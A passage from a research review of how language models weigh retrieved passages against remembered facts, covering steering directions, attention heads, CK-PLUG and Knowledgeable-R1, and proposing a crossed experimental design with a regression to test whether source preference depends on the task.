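All the scores rose, but the large gains on RGB are weak evidence of transfer because RGB also tests factual conflicts. Its documents support a false answer, and giving that answer raises the model's score. In one example, steering changed the model's answer for the 2013 Wimbledon winner from Andy Murray to Dominic Thiem, the name in the documents. Outside RGB and LoCoMo-Plus, no gain reached 5 points.

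These tests also gave credit only for using information in the prompt, and none required a model to rely on its memory when a retrieved document contradicted it. They support the claim that steering a model towards the prompt works across tasks, but the evidence that the same method can also steer it towards memory is still limited to factual questions. Even steering towards the prompt may not always affect a choice between sources. A model that breaks a formatting rule, for example, may have lost track of the rule without any remembered fact competing with it.

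The sign of α adds another uncertainty. The main text defines a positive α as a push towards memory, yet an appendix lists the successes on these tasks, including the Wimbledon answer, under positive values. The paper does not explain whether the researchers reversed the sign for these tasks or a push meant to favour memory made the models follow the prompt.

With this method, as with Minder and colleagues' dial, a person has to choose the source and how strongly to steer the model toward it, because neither adjusts to the task.

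### Whether models use these directions unaided

Pushing a model's activations strongly along a direction can change its answer even if the model does not normally rely on that direction. In *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026) therefore used amounts that occur naturally. They worded the same false claim with more or less authority, as in "The grass is definitely purple" and "There is an unverified rumor that the grass is purple." Models followed the confident version far more often. The researchers computed a direction for authority from prompts whose claims were true, then swapped only the amount of that direction between matching false prompts.

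The exchange reproduced 34% of the effect of authority in Qwen2.5 7B, 28% in Llama 3.1 8B and 15% in OLMo 2 7B. The paper's figures are twice as large because it adds the results of exchanging in both directions, so a complete reversal would be 200%.

The researchers repeated the experiment with questions about what objects are made of. On these questions, the direction learned from them (the material direction) reproduced 29% of the effect, but the colour direction reproduced only 4%. On colour questions, the colour direction reproduced 37% and the material direction 11%. The amounts transferred much better than the directions did. Inserting amounts from colour prompts along the material direction reproduced 34% of the effect. The two sets of questions may therefore use a similar signal but represent it along different directions.

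A direction can also carry information while having little effect on the answer. A direction found with questions about states distinguished confident from doubtful prompts almost perfectly on questions about countries, and vice versa. But swapping the two kinds of prompts' values along it at any single layer changed how often the model followed the claim by less than 4 percentage points.

These results are compatible with those of Lou and colleagues, who pushed harder and used a different contrast. A strong push along a shared direction could affect many tasks even if each normally relies more on its own direction. Shih and colleagues caution that differences in how they sampled prompts may explain part of the poor transfer. They also used only factual questions, so they compared subjects rather than tasks with different standards of correctness.

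### Attention heads that switch roles

Earlier research divided attention heads into "memory heads" and "context heads", each serving one source. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that this division does not hold when the style of the passage changes. They disabled heads one at a time in a small Gemma model as it answered questions about capital cities. They selected the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of a false answer when the passage stated it in one sentence. When the passage was a coherent paragraph supporting the false answer, disabling either of two of these heads lowered that probability. Removing one of those two raised the probability of the false answer by 13 points with the sentence and lowered it by 17 with the paragraph.

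Combining changes had unpredictable effects for a similar reason. Changing an early head alters the input to later ones, which may then behave differently. When the model was given coherent false paragraphs, disabling the most helpful head raised the probability of the remembered answer from 0.03 to 0.12, and disabling three raised it to 0.24, but disabling ten raised it to only 0.14.

Their method, JuICE, avoids this by running the model twice. It records the outputs of selected heads in a first run without intervention, then adds scaled copies of them in the second. When Gemma was given coherent false paragraphs, JuICE raised its average accuracy across six subjects from 0.2% to 73.4%, and its accuracy without a passage hardly changed. The researchers chose the heads using four examples about capitals, and the same heads worked for authors, sports and companies. A person still has to choose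 which source JuICE should favour.

The evidence for a single direction is compatible with heads that switch roles. The activations add up contributions from many heads, so the total can shift consistently even when individual heads do not. But the role switching makes it unlikely that memory and the passage each have their own dedicated set of heads.

Li and colleagues also show how this overlap could arise. They analysed a simple two-layer model trained both to recall facts and to copy a word from earlier in the text. Training stored both skills in the same attention head. When the two skills conflict, the model gives the remembered answer if

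*e*^(attention to the word to copy) × strength of copying < *e*^(attention to the subject) × strength of recall

No part of this model decides which source to trust. The stronger association simply wins.

Timing can also affect which source a model uses. In *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026) gave models that process both text and images a false written statement about a building, identified either by name or by photograph. When asked which country the building was in, Gemma 3 12B gave its remembered answer 2% of the time with a name and 83% with a photograph. When the building was named, early attention to the statement suppressed the feed-forward blocks that recall facts. The model needed more layers to identify the building from a photograph, so the suppression came too late. The larger Gemma 3 27B showed almost no difference between names and photographs.

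This kind of suppression could help explain why adding text makes a model less likely to answer from memory, an effect that Jeripity Venkata assumes in every regime. He cites two mechanisms for the effect, attention heads that fail to retain information from the passage and feed-forward blocks that overwrite that information with memory. But both would make a model rely more on memory.

### Setting the preference from outside

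Other methods do not look for a direction. Bi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Parameters vs. Context*, developed CK-PLUG, which adjusts the probabilities of the next word as the model writes. At each step, it calculates these probabilities with and without the passage and compares how uncertain they are. It measures uncertainty by entropy, which is low when one word is very likely and high when several are about equally likely:

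entropy = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

confidence gain = entropy without the passage − entropy with the passage

Suppose the model gives "Nolan" a probability of 0.9 and "Ridley" 0.1 without a passage, for an entropy of 0.47. A passage crediting Ridley Scott changes the probabilities to 0.5 each, which raises the entropy to 1, so the confidence gain is −0.53. CK-PLUG treats a negative value as a sign of conflict. It then blends memory and the passage using a setting that runs from 0 (passage) to 1 (memory). On swapped-name questions, varying the setting moved the memorisation ratio of Llama 3 8B between 9.9% and 71.9%, compared with 43.5% for the unmodified model.

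A user can set the dial or let CK-PLUG calculate it:

dial = entropy with the passage ÷ (entropy without the passage + entropy with the passage)

In the example, this gives 1 ÷ 1.47, or 0.68, which favours memory. The automatic setting depends on the model's confidence, not the task, so it could push a summary of the article towards "Nolan" even though the article credits Scott. It could also miss a persuasive false passage that makes the model more certain. Lin and colleagues give detailed test results for two models, and with both, CK-PLUG did no better than an ordinary prompt on false passages.

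Lin and colleagues' method, Knowledgeable-R1, trains the model with reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded answers more likely. During training, the model answers each question with and without a retrieved passage. The method then trains the model on the answers it gave without the passage, but with the passage added to the prompt. If memory was right and the passage wrong, the model learns to keep its remembered answer despite the passage. The method also reduces the penalty for wrong answers from memory, which keeps the model from abandoning memory just because passages usually help.

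Knowledgeable-R1 training raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5 7B from 13.5% to 43.9% on multi-step questions with false passages, while ordinary reinforcement learning with passages reached 26.9%. With true passages, Knowledgeable-R1 scored 75.1%, slightly less than ordinary reinforcement learning's 77.6%. On the questions with false passages that the model could answer unaided, it scored 89.6%, compared with 57.6%.

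After this training, the model can judge from the question and the passage which source to use, without being told. It has learned to do this only for tasks where the correct answer depends on the facts, because the training always rewards the true answer. The training doesn't teach it to report a false passage accurately when a user asks for a summary.

### What one direction would imply for distinct regimes

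If further research found one direction that controlled source choice in every situation, the three regimes could still be real patterns of behaviour. A persuasive passage, an earlier answer and an instruction might all shift the model's internal state along that direction. The finding would be evidence against a separate decision process for each regime, and it would fit the simpler account in which all the influences combine.

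Minder and colleagues found a direction for an instruction, Lou and colleagues found one for the presence of a conflicting passage, and Shih and colleagues found one for the authority of a claim. We don't yet know whether these are one direction or several. None of the three studies compared summarizing a passage with answering a factual question about it, so they cannot show whether a model's preference depends on the type of task.

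Even if researchers found that a model's internal activity differed between tasks, the difference might reflect memory rather than source preference. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) found that whether a model appears to have learned a fact depends on the task used to test it. A model might therefore follow the retrieved passage more often on one task because it recalls the fact less reliably there.

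Finding several directions would also not be enough to establish the three regimes. Questions about colours and materials both belong to the passage-alone regime, yet the direction for one worked poorly on the other. The heads that switched roles did so between two styles of passage within that regime. If each internal difference marked a new regime, there would be many more than three, and the boundaries would not match the ones Jeripity Venkata proposes.

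## How the task-dependent view could be tested

Steering experiments show that researchers can adjust a model's preference between retrieved text and memory, but not that the model adjusts it when the task changes. To test whether it does, an experimenter has to give one model the same conflict between the two sources in several tasks. The results would not show which source is right for each task or why the early studies disagreed.

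### Three predictions

Suppose a passage's only error is that it names Kraków as the capital of Poland, and the model answers "Warsaw" when asked without the passage. Each prompt below includes the passage, adapted to suit the prompt, and none specifies which source to use.

| Task | Prompt | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise | "Summarise this travel article." | Gives the capital as Kraków |
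| Extract | "Fill in the fields: country, capital, currency." | Kraków |
| Answer a current-fact question | "Which city is Poland's capital now?" | Warsaw |
| Check a claim | "Is it true that Kraków is the capital of Poland?" | No |
| Continue a fiction | "Write the scene where the envoy reaches the capital." | Sets the scene in Kraków |
| Grade | "Mark this quiz answer." (Key and pupil both say Kraków.) | Correct |

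If models choose the right source for each task in this table, they should mostly follow the passage when they summarise, extract, continue a story or grade, and mostly hold to familiar facts in the other two tasks. A difference without this reversal would be weaker evidence, because a model that follows the passage in 98% of summaries and 80% of factual questions still favours the passage in both.

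The three-regime account also predicts that the effect of memory strength depends on the task. A model that has firmly stored a fact should be much less likely to accept a false answer to a question about it. Its summaries should change little, because a model doesn't need to know Poland's capital to summarise an article about it.

The hardest prediction is that a statistical model fitted to some tasks should also predict the follow rate on new ones. The model can't use the task's name for this, so it has to use a property that researchers can assign in advance, such as whether the passage or the facts define the right answer.

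Six tasks are too few for that test. Four are passage-defined and two are fact-defined. Even if the type of task had no influence, the two fact-defined tasks would have the two lowest follow rates by chance one time in 15, because there are 15 ways to pick two tasks out of six. With twelve tasks, four of them fact-defined, the chance that those four would have the lowest follow rates falls to one in 495. Researchers could add passage-defined tasks such as translation and proofreading, and fact-defined tasks such as trip planning and medical questions.

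### What the rival explanations predict

Four other explanations could account for differences between tasks. Models may merely follow explicit instructions about which source to use. They may weigh how reliable each source is, with the task having no separate effect. The differences may come from the wording of the prompts. Or every influence, including the task, may strengthen or weaken a single general preference for one source over the other.

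| Explanation | No source named | Article labelled unreliable | Same task reworded | Effect of memory strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-dependent view | Preference reverses between tasks | Changes factual answers, not summaries | Smaller effect than a change of task | Strong in some tasks, weak in others |
| Instructions only | Tasks do not differ | Little effect | Little effect | No difference between tasks |
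| Reliability only | Tasks do not differ if reliability is equal | Moves every task towards memory | Little effect | Same in every task |
| Wording only | Differences shrink as wordings accumulate | No prediction | As large as a change of task | No stable pattern |
| One adjustable preference | Preference may reverse | Same shift in every task | No prediction | Same in every task |

The reliability explanation has strong support on factual questions. Qwen2.5 7B followed a false claim about an object's colour 14% of the time when Shih and colleagues presented it as a rumour, and 90% of the time when they presented it with authority. Naming a credible source, citing evidence or reporting a consensus also affected the rate, but replacing "I might be wrong" with "I am certain" changed it by only about one percentage point.

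Researchers could separate the effects of reliability and task by labelling the travel article as the work of an error-prone publisher. The label should make factual answers rely less on the article but leave summaries unchanged. If it shifted summaries towards "Warsaw" as much as it shifted factual answers, the task would have no effect beyond that of reliability.

Shih and colleagues also found that a prompt's wording can hide an effect as well as create one. They added redundant sentences to some prompts, stating that each name referred to itself and telling the model to output each answer unchanged. With these additions, the effect of authority fell from 45 points to 12 on questions about countries, and from 49 to about 7 on questions about states.

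The explanation based on one adjustable preference is the hardest to distinguish from the task-dependent view, because a task could shift the preference. That explanation allows reversals between tasks, but once the analysis puts all tasks on the same scale, it rules out a memory effect that is strong in one task and absent in another.

### What existing studies have already tested

Sun and colleagues came closest to the experiment described here by keeping the facts the same and varying the task. In one task, models copied the sentence that answered a question. In two others, they chose among four answers, using only the passage in one task and only their own belief in the other. In the last two, they gave both answers to a disputed question, drawing on one passage and memory in one task and on two passages in the other. The researchers tested five open models and GPT-5.2 with passages that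 matched the model's belief, contradicted it plausibly or did so absurdly.

When told to ignore all supplied text and answer from its own belief, GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% when the passage agreed with that belief, 33.7% when the passage plausibly contradicted it, and 71.8% when the contradiction was absurd. These results count against the idea that models simply obey such instructions, because full obedience would have given the same score in all three cases.

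The same passages also had different effects on two tasks that both required the model to use only the text. When the passages plausibly contradicted the model's memory, Mistral 7B's score for copying sentences barely changed (76.7 to 77.3), but its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the passage fell from 65.3% to 28.5%. The difference may be due to the task, the answer format, or both. The multiple-choice options included the model's remembered answer, which may have made the model more likely to choose it, and the copying task gave partial credit for overlapping words.

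Sun and colleagues tried weaker and stronger instructions on two models and concluded that the pattern across passages stayed the same, but their figures for Mistral do not support this. With the neutral instruction, Mistral's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the passage rose from 44.8% with agreeing passages to 57.5% with plausible contradictions, the opposite of the main result. A change of wording is one possible cause. On questions to be answered from memory, plausible contradictions lowered accuracy in both sets of results.

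Every task in that experiment with a single right answer specified which source to use. These tasks, like the two instructions that Jeripity Venkata compared, can't show whether a model works out the right source on its own.

Two studies from 2026 rely more on what the task implies. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) has models turn data records into sentences, including records that contradict what the models know. Anyone who asks for this presumably wants the sentences to match the data. A second prompt also tells the model to treat every record as authoritative and not to correct it. Comparing results under the two prompts shows how much the explicit rule adds to what the task already implies. To show whether models switch sources when the task changes, the experiment would also need a task that uses the same records but asks for the true facts.

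*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tests models on 2,685 false statements across five languages, made from exam questions. It places each statement both in prompts that ask the model to verify it and in prompts that seek information, and concludes that models respond to the errors "ambiguously and ineffectively". Both tasks are fact-defined, so a good answer to either corrects the error, and the task-dependent view predicts no reversal in which source to trust.

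Hagström and colleagues made a similar comparison when they recast factual completions as claims to check. In the new format, the models used the passages in the same way and relied on the same internal mechanisms. The task-dependent view would predict this, since the facts define the right answer in both formats.

The best evidence that a model can infer which source to trust is still that GPT-5 successfully graded answers against false answer keys in Lee and colleagues' study. To show that GPT-5 switches to its memory when the task changes, a test would also need to show that it rejects the same false answers when asked the questions directly.

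### A crossed design

In a crossed design, researchers test every combination of the factors' levels, so no two factors always change together.

| Factor | Levels |
|---|---|
| Task | The six tasks above, or preferably more |
| Source cue | Explicit, implied, absent |
| Passage truth | True, false |
| Passage coherence | Swapped name, fluent article |
| Stated reliability | No label, label warning of frequent errors |
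| Prior commitment | None, the model's own answer in an earlier turn |
| Memory strength | A score from repeated probes |

An explicit cue tells the model which source to use. In every task, half of these prompts should name the passage and half should name memory, so that the instruction sometimes conflicts with the source that suits the task. An implied cue gives only the user's purpose, such as "I'm checking this article before we print it" or "I'm filling in a visa form". Prompts with no cue contain only the request.

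An experiment can't vary the truth of a passage fully independently of the model's memory. If a true passage contradicts the model's memory, that memory must be wrong, and wrong memories are often weak. To compare true and false passages fairly, researchers need cases where the model's memory is strong but wrong, such as popular misconceptions and facts that changed after its training.

The passage should also appear to have the same author in every task. *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (2026) treats a user's claim and a document's claim as separate sources that a model may weigh differently. If the error came from an article in the summary task but from the user in the factual question, the effect of changing the author could be mistaken for an effect of the task.

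Some test passages should not conflict with the model's memory. *CUB* (2025), a benchmark of methods for improving how models use supplied text, gives 11 models equal shares of correct, conflicting and irrelevant passages. The irrelevant passages show how much adding any text weakens recall.

#### Measuring what the model believes

Researchers should ask for the model's belief several times and in the format of each task. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* tracked 230 facts through the training of a 7-billion-parameter model, using six formats, including open questions, multiple choice and true-or-false statements. If the model stored each fact once for use in every format, it should have been able to recall a fact from one format in any other format it had mastered. In 47.9% of the cases tested, it could not do so by the expected point in training. In the finished model, 23% of the variation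 in the probability of right answers came from particular combinations of fact and format.

A suitable probe for grading would be to have the model mark the answer without a key. The model can't summarize without a passage, so the nearest equivalent for summaries is to ask it for a short profile of Poland and check which capital it gives.

Luo and colleagues warn against reusing the "memory answers" in the ConflictQA dataset. These are the answers GPT-4 gave from memory when researchers built the dataset, and newer models may answer differently.

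Repeated sampling can also reveal a second stored answer. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, tested 32 models on 1,094 facts on which public sources disagree, such as whether Mother Teresa was born on 26 or 27 August 1910. The best model gave both accounts on 52.4% of the questions and only one on most of the rest. If a model answers "26 August" and the passage gives "27 August", the passage may agree with something else the model learned.

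#### Matched passages and scoring

Each question needs one false answer that stays the same in every task. The plausibility of that answer matters, because a model may accept Kraków, a former capital, as Poland's capital but reject London. True and false passages should differ as little as possible. *MemoReason* (2026) criticises experiments that compare one set of factual questions with a different set of fictitious ones, because one set may be harder. Lai and Huang use a better design, in which the true and false passages are written for the same question and matched for length.

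Replies should fall into the usual groups of "followed", "held" and "neither", but claim checks and grades should test both cities. If asked only about Kraków, a model that answers "no" to everything would appear to hold to memory. A pair of replies counts as "followed" if the model accepts Kraków and rejects Warsaw, "held" if it does the opposite, and "neither" if it gives the same verdict on both.

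The experiment is large but affordable. Six tasks, three cues and two levels each of coherence, reliability and prior commitment give 144 combinations per question. With 300 questions, each model would be tested on 43,200 combinations, not counting the second verdicts for claims and grades. Jeripity Venkata paid about $110 for 9,970 calls. At that price, one reply to each combination would cost about $480 per model, but fluent articles would cost more because they are longer than his single sentences.

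### Why one wording per task is not enough

Jeripity Venkata's two instructions changed DeepSeek V3's follow rate by 29 points. Suppose a study uses one prompt for a summary task and one for a factual question, and finds a gap of that size between them. The table shows two invented models that would both produce this result. The study would report only the first column of figures.

| Follow rate | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 | Average |
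|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, summary | 85% | 88% | 81% | 86% | 85% |
| Model A, factual question | 56% | 52% | 59% | 57% | 56% |
| Model B, summary | 85% | 58% | 74% | 63% | 70% |
| Model B, factual question | 56% | 83% | 61% | 80% | 70% |

Model A's preference depends on the task, while Model B's depends on the wording and has the same average in both tasks. With only the first wording, both models have a gap of 85 − 56 = 29 points. Testing thousands more questions with that wording would measure the 85% and the 56% more precisely but would not distinguish the two models.

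The size of the problem depends on how much follow rates vary between wordings. Suppose they have a standard deviation of 15 points within each task, which is modest next to the 95-point swing that Fouilhé and colleagues found in one model. With *k* wordings per task, the gap between two task averages varies by chance with this standard deviation:

chance variation = 15 × √(2 ÷ *k*)

With one wording per task, the gap between two tasks varies by chance with a standard deviation of 21 points. If this variation follows a normal distribution, two tasks that do not differ would show a gap of at least 29 points about 17% of the time. With ten wordings per task, the standard deviation falls to 6.7 points, and a gap of 29 would almost never arise by chance.

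A standard significance test accounts for the sampling of questions but not the choice of instructions. Jeripity Venkata's 29-point result has a *p*-value below 0.001, so a different set of questions would be unlikely to remove it, but different instructions might.

Statisticians call this mistake the fixed-effect fallacy. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) explains it with a 1964 thought experiment in which two researchers compare how people handle nouns and verbs. Each picks a random sample of words, and they reach opposite conclusions, both statistically significant, because each result holds only for the words sampled. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) adds that a single reply can mislead in the same way, since random variation between replies may look like an effect of the prompt.

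The wording of a grading prompt can also change which answer a judge prefers. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested two judges on ten questions each, using two grading prompts with the same meaning and 20 trials per prompt. The preferred answer changed with the prompt in 5 of the 20 combinations of judge and question.

Some changes of wording, however, can change the task. "Summarise this article accurately" could mean accurate to the article or accurate about the world. People who do not know the hypothesis should confirm that each version still describes the same task, and researchers should settle the list of versions before they see any results.

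### The regression

A regression can separate these influences by estimating the effect of each while holding the others constant. For replies that follow the passage or hold to memory, it could take this form:

log(*P*(follow) ÷ *P*(hold)) = *a* + task + *b* × strength + *c*(task) × strength + cue + (task × cue) + reliability + (task × reliability) + truth + coherence + commitment + item + wording

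The left side is the logarithm of the odds of following. It is 0 when following and holding are equally likely and 1.4 when following is about four times as likely.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *a* | Starting level: a factual question with average memory strength and no cue, label or earlier answer |
| task | How far another task raises or lowers that level |
| *b* × strength | Effect of memory strength on factual questions |
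| *c*(task) × strength | How much that effect differs in another task |
| cue, task × cue | Effect of naming or implying a source, and how it differs between tasks |
| reliability, task × reliability | Effect of the warning label, and how it differs between tasks |
| truth, coherence, commitment | Effects of a true passage, a fluent passage and an earlier answer |
| item | How much more or less often the model follows the passage on this particular question |
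| wording | The same for this particular phrasing of the task |

A second equation with the same terms should compare "neither" with "held", so that a task with many refusals does not appear to favour memory.

The regression treats item and wording as random effects, which means it treats the questions and phrasings in the study as samples from larger populations and estimates how much those populations vary. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) handles items and prompts this way so that its conclusions extend to others that researchers could have sampled. It treats the choice of model as fixed because researchers pick models deliberately. It also allows a prompt's effect to vary from item to item.

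The task may also affect some questions more than others. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends adding random slopes when a condition varies within items, which here would let the task effect vary by question. Jeripity Venkata's main regressions account for repeated items but use popularity as the only predictor. Even with more predictors, they could not have estimated a wording effect, because each condition had only one wording.

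#### Testing the effect of memory strength

The term *c*(task) tests whether memory strength matters in some tasks and not in others. If it were zero for every task, strength would change the odds equally in all of them, as one adjustable preference implies. Follow rates near 100% could hide a difference between tasks, as they may have hidden an effect of popularity in Jeripity Venkata's passage-alone results.

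Suppose *a* is 1.4 and *b* is −0.9, with strength measured in standard deviations, and a summary adds 3 to the log odds. The table gives the follow rates if strength affects summaries as much as factual questions (*c* = 0) and if it does not affect them at all (*c* = 0.9).

| Task | Average memory | Strong memory (+1) |
|---|---|---|
| Factual question | 80.2% | 62.2% |
| Summary, *c* = 0 | 98.8% | 97.1% |
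| Summary, *c* = 0.9 | 98.8% | 98.8% |

With *c* = 0, a researcher who compared percentages might report two regimes where there is only one. The two summary rows differ by only 1.7 points, so the study would need a great many summaries to tell them apart. Using absurd errors or an instruction to rely on memory would be easier, because either could lower follow rates on summaries to a range where the effect would show.

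### Constructed passages and real documents

Results from constructed passages may not hold for real ones, even when the experiment is well designed. Hagström and colleagues tested this by comparing results on their fact-checking dataset of 5,490 claim-passage pairs with results on two constructed datasets: CounterFact, which uses templates, and ConflictQA, which includes fluent passages written by language models.

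Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B judged each claim "True", "False" or "None", first without the passage and then with it. For each verdict, the researchers measured the change in its probability as a share of the largest change possible:

if the probability rises: change = (with passage − without) ÷ (1 − without)

if the probability falls: change = (with passage − without) ÷ without

The score is the average of the three changes, with the sign reversed for the two verdicts that the passage did not support. Suppose a passage refutes a claim, and the probability of "False" rises from 0.30 to 0.65 while "True" falls from 0.60 to 0.30 and "None" from 0.10 to 0.05. Each probability has moved half as far as it could in that direction, so the changes are 0.5, −0.5 and −0.5, and the score is (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5) ÷ 3 = 0.5. A score of 1 means the model moved completely to the passage's verdict, and a negative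 score means it moved away.

On the constructed datasets, the models relied much more on passages that supported a claim than on passages that refuted it. Refuting passages often made the models less likely to judge the claim false. On real passages this was rare, and supporting passages had less influence. The constructed data therefore exaggerated both the influence of supporting passages and the models' resistance to refuting ones.

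Single features of a passage also predicted little about whether models would use it. In ConflictQA, similarity to the claim correlated most strongly with use of supporting passages, but the correlation was weak on real documents. References to outside sources mattered little in either case. The models used refuting passages more when they came from fact-checking sites, perhaps because such sites combine direct language with several arguments. An experiment that varies one feature at a time could miss the effect of such combinations.

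These results come from two fairly small open models and one kind of task, and the correlations do not establish causes. They show that an effect measured on constructed passages may differ in size on real ones, but they do not show whether a reversal between tasks would disappear on real passages.

Researchers could fit the regression to constructed passages and use it to predict replies to real documents in the same tasks. News corrections would be a useful source because the original article contains a naturally occurring error and the corrected version provides a closely matched true passage.

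### Results that would refute the view

The behaviour claim would fail for a model if its preference for retrieved text or memory varied no more between tasks than between wordings of one task when the prompt named no source. It would also fail if tasks differed only when the prompt named a source. The reliability explanation would be enough if a reliability label moved summaries towards memory as strongly as it moved factual answers, and controlling for reliability in the regression left no difference between tasks.

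A result that is not statistically significant would not by itself refute the task-dependent view. Researchers need to decide beforehand how small a difference counts as no difference, such as 10 points, and then show that the measured difference, plus or minus its margin of error, stays within that limit. With a standard deviation of 15 points between wordings, ten wordings per task give a 95% margin of about ±13 points, which is too wide even if the measured difference is zero. Eighteen wordings per task reduce the margin to ±9.8 points.

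The three-regime account could be wrong even if the behaviour claim is right. If preference reversed between tasks but memory strength changed the odds equally in all of them, models would be adapting by shifting a single preference. It would count against that simpler explanation if memory strength had a strong effect on factual questions and none on summaries, measured where preference is not close to 100%.

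The prediction about new tasks should be tested against a regression that already includes memory strength, reliability, coherence, cues and earlier answers. The prediction would fail if adding the type of task did not improve forecasts for tasks left out of the fitting. If the type of task improved forecasts only for tasks already in the data, it would describe past results but would not help predict what a model will do with a new kind of request.
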